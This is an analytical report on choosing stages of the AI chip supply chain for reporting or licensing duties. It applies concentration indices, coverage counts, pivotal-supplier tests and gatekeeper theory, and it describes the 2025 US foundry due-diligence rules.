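# Choosing points in the AI compute supply chain for reporting or licensing

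## The AI compute supply chain and the duties that can be placed on it

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic these systems need. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The largest developers use hundreds of thousands of these chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a small town. Governments have come to see this equipment as a means of regulating AI. They can require companies to disclose who holds large amounts of compute, or to get permission before selling, shipping or using it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) set out the idea in its present form.

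A reporting or licensing duty has to fall on companies, and a chip passes through many of them between the factory and the team that trains a model. The point of regulation is the stage whose companies carry the duty. To choose one, a government first needs to know which companies operate at each stage and what it wants from them.

### From lithography machine to AI developer

Production of nearly all advanced AI chips depends on a machine that only one company makes. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Its customers include the foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and for AI chips the foundry that matters is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly the entire world supply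 passes through TSMC, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD drew up the design. (Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them.)

TSMC's market share depends on which chips are counted. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including phone chips, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). For AI chips alone, the company's leadership claimed 99 percent in 2024, a figure that Jackson and Hogg (2025) repeat without checking it in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD's competition committee. That would leave 1 percent for all other manufacturers, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

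TSMC makes the logic die, the part of an AI chip that calculates. Next to it sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory and the chip's most expensive component. Three companies make most HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Jackson and Hogg cite an HBM share of over 50 percent for SK hynix in 2025. *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Samsung led in DRAM, the family of memory that includes HBM, with 38 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 against 29 percent for SK hynix. Shares of the wider market are again a poor guide to who leads in the part used for AI chips.

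Packaging joins the die and the memory. Independent packaging companies, which US rules call OSATs (for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), do this work for much of the chip industry. The leading ones are ASE, Amkor, JCET and Tongfu. For most AI chips, however, the memory makers ship their HBM to TSMC, which combines it with the die in the final package. Jackson and Hogg describe TSMC, Samsung and Intel as trying to outsource less of their advanced packaging. So the foundry is often also the packaging company.

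The chip designer acts at the start of the supply chain and again at this point, as the seller. Nvidia sells to anyone the law allows. By the end of 2025, it accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped. Because its chips are powerful, they provided over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. AMD is its closest direct rival. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and these chips may never appear in sales figures, though a supplier's records can still reveal them. For example, Google obtains its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

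Server assemblers, including large ones such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro, then build the chips into racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The racks go to a data-centre operator, who supplies the building, the power connection and the cooling. A cloud provider rents out the resulting capacity. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Next in size are specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, which do little except rent out AI chips. AI developers are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI tracks the compute use of five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

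No single government has direct authority over the whole chain, because the manufacturing stages are largely in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, while most of the designers, cloud providers and developers are American. Some companies also operate at several stages. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out capacity and develops its own AI models, so a duty on "cloud providers" and a duty on "AI developers" would both apply to it.

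### Who makes, owns, houses and uses a chip

When people say that a company "has" compute, they may mean that it designs the chips, owns them, houses them or rents them. In one common arrangement, Nvidia designs a chip, has TSMC manufacture it and sells it to CoreWeave. CoreWeave owns the chip but installs it in a hall leased from a colocation company such as Digital Realty, which runs the building and sells space and power to tenants. OpenAI rents the chip from CoreWeave and trains a model on it. Nvidia knows who bought the chip, and CoreWeave knows who is renting it. The colocation company can see how much electricity CoreWeave uses but little else, and only OpenAI knows for certain what the chip is computing.

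Even at the top of the industry, the company that owns AI compute is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, for a time the largest AI site in the world, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, as its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity on which OpenAI and Anthropic run. AI developers that own large fleets may also use less or more than they own. Google's fleet serves its cloud customers and its other businesses as well as Google DeepMind, and Meta, one of the largest owners, has signed deals to rent more, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. These arrangements are from 2025 and may change, since both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want compute of their own.

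Location is also a poor guide to who uses AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that customers can use many of the machines that provide it remotely.

### Reporting, licensing and what a regulator is after

A reporting duty requires a company to tell the authorities, for example, that it has built a cluster of a certain size or rented one to a foreign customer. The company does not need permission to do these things. A licensing duty requires the company to get permission before a sale, transfer or use can go ahead.

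Either kind of duty can serve several aims, and the right firm to place it on depends on the aim. A regulator may want to know about very large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models. The developer always knows about these. A cloud provider may only see that a customer has rented many chips for a long time, and the amount of capacity rented is only a rough indication of how much training is taking place. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

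The regulator may instead want to keep compute from barred customers, such as companies under export controls. A barred company that rents chips abroad never takes delivery of them, so customs officers have nothing to inspect and the cloud provider is the firm best placed to notice. Diversion is a different problem, in which someone buys chips lawfully and then passes them on to a place where they are not allowed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The wide range suggests that chips are hard to track once they leave their first buyer.

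A firm with a reporting duty only needs to be able to see the activity, while a firm with a licensing duty must also be able to refuse it, and the refusal must be effective. Gaps in coverage also do more harm under licensing. If a tenth of all compute lies outside a reporting duty, the regulator's totals will be about a tenth too low, and it may be able to estimate the rest from other sources. But if the same tenth lies outside a licensing duty, an applicant who fails to get a licence can try to get compute there.

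Licensing draws heavier objections than reporting. Sastry and colleagues note the concern that it would keep newcomers out of the market, centralise power and give established firms an opportunity to capture the regulator. Reporting is less burdensome but still carries risks, because the reported figures are commercially and strategically sensitive, and a government office that collects them becomes a target for espionage.

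### The 2024 case for regulating through compute

The question of where in the supply chain to regulate arises from Sastry and colleagues' version of the argument that hardware matters for AI policy, which they credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as among the first to notice. They start by comparing the three inputs an AI system needs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm, or a leaked model, almost for free. Chips are physical objects, and a chip running one user's computation is not available to another. Sastry and colleagues also want regulators to act while a model is still in development, because running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so finding everyone who runs it would be very hard.

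From there they argue that compute has four properties that make it governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few firms supply it.

Outsiders can find many large AI clusters because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking, and the buildings that house such clusters need permits and power lines. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its researchers now cover 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. That is impressive for a research institute without legal powers, but it still leaves out more than half. According to the 2024 paper, finding a building also does not reveal which models run inside. To learn that, the owner would have to monitor its customers' work, which would intrude on their privacy.

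Excludability means that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging the network cable. This gives a cloud provider power over its customers. The seller of an ordinary chip has no such power after the sale, because the buyer possesses the chip.

Quantifying compute requires a common unit, because chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be meaningful. Analysts therefore convert quantities of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a number format that developers now widely use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export rules use a related measure for individual chips, total processing performance (TPP),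 which multiplies peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit width of the numbers. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000. The TPP of a TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as high, or about 37,000.

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* was published. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

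H100-equivalents and TPP are both based on chips' rated specifications, and they leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips. That omission is growing more serious. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. A legal threshold in either unit would have missed much of that difference.

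The remaining property is the number of suppliers, which matters most in choosing a point of regulation and which the following sections test. If a handful of companies stand between the raw silicon and every large user, a government need only deal with those companies. In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues pointed to ASML as the only maker of EUV machines, to TSMC as the manufacturer of the large majority of advanced AI chips, and to Nvidia's share of over 90 percent in the design of data-centre GPUs. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute of Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's lead authors, compared the compute chain with nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some stages of the compute chain have one to three.

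Only some stages of the supply chain are concentrated in a few firms. The same paper counted tens of organisations among frontier developers. Nvidia's share was 90 percent in the earlier estimate, which covered GPUs, but is about two-thirds in Epoch AI's later figures, which cover all AI computing capacity, including TPUs and other in-house chips. Both estimates may be right, because they cover different dates and markets. The number of firms a duty would have to reach depends on the stage and on how its market is defined.

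## How concentration indices and bottleneck tests work

The number of firms a duty must cover depends on how the firms at that stage divide the market. Competition authorities have two standard ways to measure this division. The simpler is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms. If the top three cloud providers hold 63 percent of their market, the three-firm ratio is 63 percent, whether each has 21 percent or one has 61 percent and the other two have 1 percent each.

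The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes that difference into account. Analysts square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a single seller gives 10,000 and a hundred equal firms give 100. Squaring gives more weight to the largest firms. Three firms with 21 percent each contribute 1,323 points, while three firms with 61, 1 and 1 percent contribute 3,723, even though each group holds 63 percent of the market.

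To make the HHI easier to picture, economists divide 10,000 by it to get the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. An HHI of 2,500 corresponds to 4 equal-sized firms, and an HHI of 8,000 corresponds to 1.25.

### What the 1,800 line is for

The 2023 merger guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice classify a US market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it would leave the HHI above 1,800 and raise it by more than 100 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Under the 2010 guidelines, the corresponding figures were 2,500 and 200. A merger can also trigger the presumption by giving the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market, according to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know*.

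The threshold stayed in place after a change of administration. According to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*, both agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

The guidelines are meant to predict whether a merger will weaken competition, so they use both the level of the HHI and the change in it. When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. A merger of two firms with 10 percent each adds 200 points, and a merger of two with 5 percent each adds 50.

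Competition authorities treat concentration as a warning sign, but it helps an official deciding who should report on AI compute, because there are fewer firms to register, inspect and penalise. The threshold of 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not separate markets where a reporting duty is practical from those where it is not.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), an August working paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, is the most complete attempt to compare concentration across the stages of the AI supply chain. Akimitsu collected market shares for each stage and compared the HHIs. The table shows the HHI for each stage that matters here and the effective number of firms calculated from it.

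| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Effective number of firms | Origin of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Synergy Research Group |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | TrendForce |
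| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 | Sole maker |

Concentration rises steadily towards the start of the chain. Akimitsu argues that public debate has focused on the wrong end, since cloud and AI models both fall below the 1,800 threshold while the stages that supply them are far above it. Many of those upstream stages are also abroad, outside the jurisdiction of US merger review.

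Akimitsu tends to understate concentration. Where a source groups small firms together, Akimitsu includes their combined share in the size of the market but does not square it, in effect assuming that the remainder is split among a great many tiny firms. This choice hardly matters for packaging, because TSMC's 90 percent share alone gives an index of 8,100, and the index would be 8,200 if a single rival held the other 10 percent.

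The quality of the shares matters more. Akimitsu grades figures as measured (from a primary count or official statistic), derived (computed from measured parts), modelled (estimated on stated assumptions) or proxy (a substitute with a known gap). The cloud figure is a proxy because it uses revenue in place of installed computing capacity. Several chip figures are unaudited estimates by analysts and trade trackers. Akimitsu has published the data and code, so others can check the arithmetic, but they mostly can't inspect the market-research firms' methods. The compilation is also the work of one author, and it has no firm-level index for two obvious candidates for regulation, the makers of leading-edge chips and the companies that design AI chips.

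Market boundaries need as much care as market shares. Akimitsu draws each market around a single production step and argues that a high index therefore reflects a real bottleneck. That is plausible for EUV machines. But the packaging market is defined as CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own process, so TSMC's share is high almost by definition. The index cannot show whether Samsung or Intel could package the same chips.

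The cloud index is too broad because it includes revenue from ordinary web hosting and storage. It is also too narrow because it leaves out Meta, which had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its ownership figures but was one of the largest owners of AI chips.

### Who owns AI compute: a worked example

Epoch AI's ownership estimates allow a calculation closer to what a regulator needs, because they measure computing capacity and include companies that rent none of it out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI chip sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million of these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figures for the other four hyperscalers come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), a press account of the same dataset,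 and those for CoreWeave and SpaceXAI from Epoch AI's description of its methods.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared | Running total of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 | 42.5% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 | 55.0% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 | 66.3% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 | 71.3% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 | 75.5% |
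| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 | 78.3% |

The squared shares of the five hyperscalers add up to about 1,240, equivalent to eight equal firms. This is a minimum because it leaves out all other owners. Oracle is the fifth-largest owner, so no smaller owner has more than 5 percent of compute. The remaining 29 percent can therefore add at most 29 × 5, or about 145 points, which caps the index near 1,385.

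These inputs are uncertain. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers most holdings from Nvidia's revenue statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Its range for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. With everything else fixed, that range gives an index between about 1,030 and 1,370 for the five. Epoch AI's summaries also differ slightly, with the hyperscalers at 71 percent on its data page and about two-thirds in its newsletter, but neither this difference nor the TPU range brings the index near 1,800.

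Ownership of AI compute is not highly concentrated by the merger guidelines' standard, but a reporting duty on five companies would cover about 71 percent of that compute.

The choice of what to count can also change which companies lead. If a regulator counted only purchases of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025, Epoch AI's estimates would give Microsoft 21 percent, Meta 13, Amazon and Google 9 each, and Oracle 7 or 8. The five would account for about 60 percent, with an index near 830. Google would drop from first place to a tie for third because most of its capacity is in TPUs, which are not part of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's wider dataset also excludes the in-house chips that Microsoft and Meta design, though Epoch AI believes there are far fewer of these than of Google's or Amazon's.

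### The number a regulator needs

The gap between these two results comes from asking the wrong thing of the HHI. A regulator placing a duty wants the coverage count, the fewest firms whose combined share reaches a chosen level of coverage. With the firms in order of size, the coverage count for a target c is the smallest n for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ c

The coverage count reverses the calculation used for the concentration ratio. An analyst chooses a share and finds how many firms account for it, instead of choosing the number of firms and finding their combined share.

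Markets with nearly the same HHI can differ widely in how many firms a regulator would need to cover a given share. In one hypothetical market, a single firm has 42 percent and 58 others have 1 percent each, for an HHI of 1,822. In another, five firms have 19 percent each and five more have 1 percent each, for an HHI of 1,810. A merger authority would see almost the same concentration in both, but to cover 70 percent of the market, a regulator would need 29 firms in the first and only four in the second.

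At the end of 2025, covering half of all AI compute took three owners, covering 70 percent took five, and covering 75 percent took six. Each further firm adds very little. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of computing capacity, adding all 15 to the seven owners in the table would raise coverage by less than 4.3 percentage points, to at most 82.5 percent. The rest belongs to Chinese companies, which together own just over 5 percent, to dozens of other small clouds, and to firms such as Tesla, whose 120,000 H100-equivalents are 0.6 percent of the total.

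Gaps in coverage do more harm under licensing than under reporting, so the shape of this curve favours reporting. Licensing only the five hyperscalers would miss more than a quarter of the world's compute, and closing that gap at the ownership stage would mean finding and supervising dozens of small firms, many of them abroad.

Coverage also depends on which compute is relevant to the aim. If the aim is to stop barred customers from renting chips, the compute that Meta keeps for itself and that Google uses for search and advertising should not count. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear whether cloud customers, in-house AI laboratories or other products use the most hyperscaler capacity. The 71 percent figure measures ownership, and nobody has published a reliable equivalent for rentable compute.

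A law would normally set a size threshold instead of naming firms. At the end of 2025, a threshold of 1 million H100-equivalents would have covered five owners, and one of 500,000 at least seven. Because the world's stock of chips is growing quickly, a fixed threshold covers more owners each year. The law would also have to define ownership. Epoch AI attributes all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI for simplicity, although outside investors own part of it. If the law treated each investment vehicle as a separate owner, a company could split a large fleet into pieces below the threshold.

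### Substitution and the hypothetical monopolist

Market shares measure how a stage is divided among firms, but not whether customers could avoid that stage. To test whether they could, competition authorities use the hypothetical monopolist test, which they developed to decide where one market ends and another begins.

The analyst starts with a narrow group of products, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and asks whether a hypothetical firm that controlled all of them could profitably make a small but significant and lasting increase in price, usually 5 percent. If the increase would lose money because too many buyers would switch to other products, the analyst adds the closest substitute, perhaps AMD's GPUs, and repeats the test. The market is the first group for which the increase would be profitable.

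How many buyers would have to leave? Suppose that the seller keeps a margin m on each unit, as a fraction of the price, and raises the price by a fraction s. Its profit on each remaining sale goes up from m to m + s, so it comes out ahead unless it loses more than this fraction of its sales:

critical loss = s / (m + s)

With a margin of 60 percent and a price increase of 5 percent, the critical loss is 5/65, or about 8 percent. When margins are high, losing even a few customers makes a price increase unprofitable, so even modest switching would widen the market definition.

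The test has a known weakness when the seller already has market power. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would reduce its profit, and at that price some customers will be ready to switch even to poor alternatives. An analyst who starts from the current price may then mistake those alternatives for real competition. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. The risk is real for AI chips, because the leading seller earns very high margins.

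A regulator can adapt the test by replacing the price increase with the burden of the duty. For example, it could ask whether the customers of interest would accept a rule requiring every domestic cloud provider to identify its customers, or would instead buy their own chips or rent from a provider in another country. Any supply outside the duty counts as a substitute here, even an identical product. In antitrust analysis, a Malaysian data centre with Nvidia GPUs is not a substitute because it belongs to the same market, but it is a very good substitute for a customer trying to avoid an American reporting rule.

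The burden of a reporting or licensing duty may have little to do with price. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. The metal gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price would barely affect the price of the chip, but losing the supply could stop production. For a small but essential input, the cost of filling in reports will barely raise the price the final buyer pays, but a refused or delayed licence can hold up the entire product.

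### Pivotal suppliers

Electricity regulators test more directly whether buyers can do without a particular firm. Electricity is expensive to store, and in the short run most customers use about the same amount whatever it costs. On a hot afternoon, when nearly every power station is running, a firm with a small share of capacity may be able to charge almost any price because the other suppliers can't meet demand without it. Such a firm is called a pivotal supplier. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission screens for pivotal suppliers when it decides whether a company may sell power at market rates.

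The usual measure is the residual supply index. For supplier i, it is

RSIᵢ = (total capacity − capacity of i) / total demand

If the result is below 1, the other suppliers cannot meet demand on their own and supplier i is pivotal.

In high-bandwidth memory, whether a supplier is pivotal can matter more than its market share. Akimitsu's concentration index of 4,174, with a leader at 57 percent, implies that the other two makers have about 22 and 21 percent. Suppose these shares reflect capacity, total capacity is 100 units, and the industry has sold out, so demand is also 100. Without the smallest maker, the other two can supply 79 units. Its residual supply index is 0.79, so even the smallest maker is pivotal.

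Now suppose that demand falls to 75 units. The index for the smallest maker rises to 79/75, or 1.05, so buyers could do without it. They could also do without the middle maker, at 78/75, but still not the leader, at 43/75. The fall in demand increases spare capacity, but the HHI stays at 4,174 because market shares do not measure spare capacity. Real memory markets are less flexible than this example. A chip designer has to test and approve each maker's memory before using it, so a rival's spare capacity may take months to become useful.

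A licensing duty on a pivotal supplier is sure to be effective only if the aim is to restrict total supply. Export controls and similar rules aim to stop particular buyers, whose demand is usually a small part of the total. If a barred buyer wants 2 of the 100 units, and only the two largest memory makers need a licence, the third still has 21 units to sell. The buyer needs only about a tenth of these and can outbid another customer for them. Both licensed firms are pivotal, but neither can keep memory from this buyer. For a targeted refusal, it is more useful to compare the buyer's demand with the capacity outside the duty, because even a small amount of that capacity may be enough to supply the buyer.

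The pivotal-supplier test does show how much damage a badly run duty could do. If a backlog of licence applications stopped the smallest memory maker from shipping for three months while the industry was sold out, a fifth of that quarter's demand would go unmet, and most of the affected buyers would have done nothing wrong. A reporting duty is much less risky in this respect, provided firms can ship before they file.

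### Denying access and gathering information

A stage can be a perfect bottleneck and still be a poor source of information. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew this distinction in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), a study of how states exploit the hubs of global networks. A state with authority over a hub may be able to cut off its adversaries (the chokepoint effect) and may also be able to learn from the traffic that passes through (the panopticon effect). Akimitsu borrows these terms.

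One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. SWIFT served both purposes because nearly every international bank depended on it and its messages identified who was paying whom.

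Few stages of the compute supply chain are both hard to bypass and informative about who uses the chips. ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography, so its refusal to sell a machine is very hard to get around. But it sells to only a handful of chip manufacturers and learns nothing from those sales about who will eventually rent the chips. A refusal is also imprecise, because it affects everything the factory might have made with the machine years later. A cloud provider knows its customers, their payments and how much capacity they use, but a customer it turns away may find another provider within days. ASML is therefore a better place for a licensing duty than for a duty to report on users, which fits cloud providers better.

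The two effects can also work against each other. Farrell and Newman note that states that fear being cut off from a network have reason to build or find alternatives. Likewise, if cloud providers must refuse certain customers as well as report on them, those customers will move to places where nobody reports, and the government will no longer see the activity it most wanted to watch. A government that values the information may do better to let some suspicious activity continue.

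### Third-party enforcers and tax collectors

Other fields of law have a longer record of making one company answer for what another does. Banks check for money laundering, and pharmacists refuse to dispense certain drugs without a prescription. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when it makes sense to penalise such third parties for failing to prevent misconduct. He gave four conditions:

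- Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough of the misconduct.
- The third parties have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- The law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

For compute, whether the conditions are met depends on the target. American courts can easily penalize an American AI developer with offices, staff and billions of dollars in assets, so if the government wants to know about its training runs, a duty on the developer itself may be enough. A company that uses shell firms to get chips it isn't allowed to have is much harder to punish, so the case for putting a duty on its suppliers is stronger.

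Kraakman's third condition requires both ability and willingness. A chip seller may be able to refuse a suspicious order but not want to lose the revenue, and a cloud provider may hold shares in the customer it is supposed to monitor. Penalties can make these companies more willing to act, but a company that faces a large fine for serving the wrong customer, and no penalty for turning away a legitimate one, will refuse lawful business whenever it is in doubt.

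His conditions can be met even with many gatekeepers, as long as few alternatives lie outside the duty. The United States has tens of thousands of pharmacies, and prescription rules still work fairly well because every lawful pharmacy has the same duty, so a customer gains little by trying another. A small number of firms is cheaper to supervise, but a rule that covers all of a large number of firms can be more effective than one that covers three and leaves out a fourth.

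Tax authorities face the same choice when they decide where along a supply chain to collect. Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach, in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009), estimated that a US carbon tax could cover about 80 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions with only a few thousand taxpayers. The government would collect it mostly from coal mines, oil refineries and natural gas companies, rather than from the millions of drivers and households that burn the fuel. This works because the carbon in a tonne of coal determines how much carbon dioxide it will release, almost regardless of who burns it.

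A chip's rated computing capacity is fixed when it leaves the factory, so a manufacturer or seller can report how much capacity it has supplied without knowing anything about the final user. But the same chip can train a dangerous model, recommend videos or sit in a smuggler's warehouse. If a reporting or licensing duty depends on the user or the use, information available at the factory is not enough, even if only a few factories make the chips.

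In textbook tax theory, it doesn't matter whether the buyer or the seller sends a tax to the government, because prices adjust and the same people bear the burden. Joel Slemrod argued in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?* (2008) that this is no longer true when firms differ in how easily they can evade the tax and how much it costs to monitor them. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (2016), which he wrote with three other economists, found evidence for this by comparing US states that collected diesel taxes at different stages. Moving collection from retailers to firms further up the supply chain raised both tax revenue and the amount of the tax that appeared in retail prices, probably because the upstream firms had fewer opportunities to evade.

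Tax authorities also rarely rely on one party's report. Employers and workers both report wages, and under a value-added tax, one firm's recorded sale should match another firm's recorded purchase. Similar matching could work for chips. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. A government could find such a gap by comparing the seller's records with the data centre's inventory, but not from either one alone. This is an argument for placing light reporting duties at two stages instead of a heavy one at the most concentrated stage.

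### Five questions for any point of regulation

Together, these measures and tests give five questions to put to any proposal for a duty on a particular stage:

1. How many firms would carry the duty? The coverage count gives the minimum, and the wording of the threshold and the definition of ownership determine the actual number.
2. What share of the relevant compute would they cover? The answer depends on whether the aim concerns all compute, rentable compute or only the largest clusters.
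3. What can these firms see in the ordinary course of business, and how much more could they learn at reasonable cost?
4. What can they stop, how quickly, and would they be willing to do it against their own commercial interest?
5. What escapes, and how easily could the people the duty is meant to catch move to the part it does not reach?

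## The US rules for chip factories and packaging plants

Foundries are the most concentrated stage of the compute supply chain where companies already have a legal duty. Since January 2025, US export rules have required a foundry that makes an advanced logic chip for another company to establish either who designed the chip or how large the finished product will be. A foundry that can establish neither needs a licence to ship the chip.

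The rules reach TSMC in Taiwan because US export law also covers foreign-made chips that are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the official text of the January rule, states that making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

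### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The United States has barred Huawei from buying such chips since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies as its own products and passed them on to Huawei.

The reported quantities are large but unofficial. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the Commerce Department in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024 and that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. He cited the research newsletter SemiAnalysis for both figures. The figures are compatible. If a wafer cost $10,000 and gave 60 usable dies, $500 million would have bought about 3 million dies. Moolenaar also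 wrote that TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion and has stopped serving other firms over similar concerns.

From October 2023, foundries already had to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign and investigate before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security later listed the weaknesses of this approach. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the legal performance limits. A customer can also order a die just under that threshold and have another company combine it with others in one package. In practice, the foundry had to rely on the customer's description of the chip, because even if it did the packaging, its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file, and the file might not reveal the chip's performance.

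### The presumption and the ways past it

The 2025 rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any advanced logic chip it wants to ship is a controlled AI chip, one in the export category for powerful data-centre chips. A chip counts as advanced if it is made with a manufacturing process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or if its transistors are not flat. The foundry can check this itself because it runs the process.

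That definition also takes in chips for phones, cars and network equipment, so the rule provides three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

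For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

The rule estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying the number that the process can fit in a square millimetre by the area of each die, then adding up the dies. If a process fits 100 million transistors in a square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres has about 20 billion. A package with one such die passes the test, but a package with two has 40 billion and fails. The foundry may not know whether two identical dies will be packaged separately or together. The packaging company does know, which is why the rule gives it a role.

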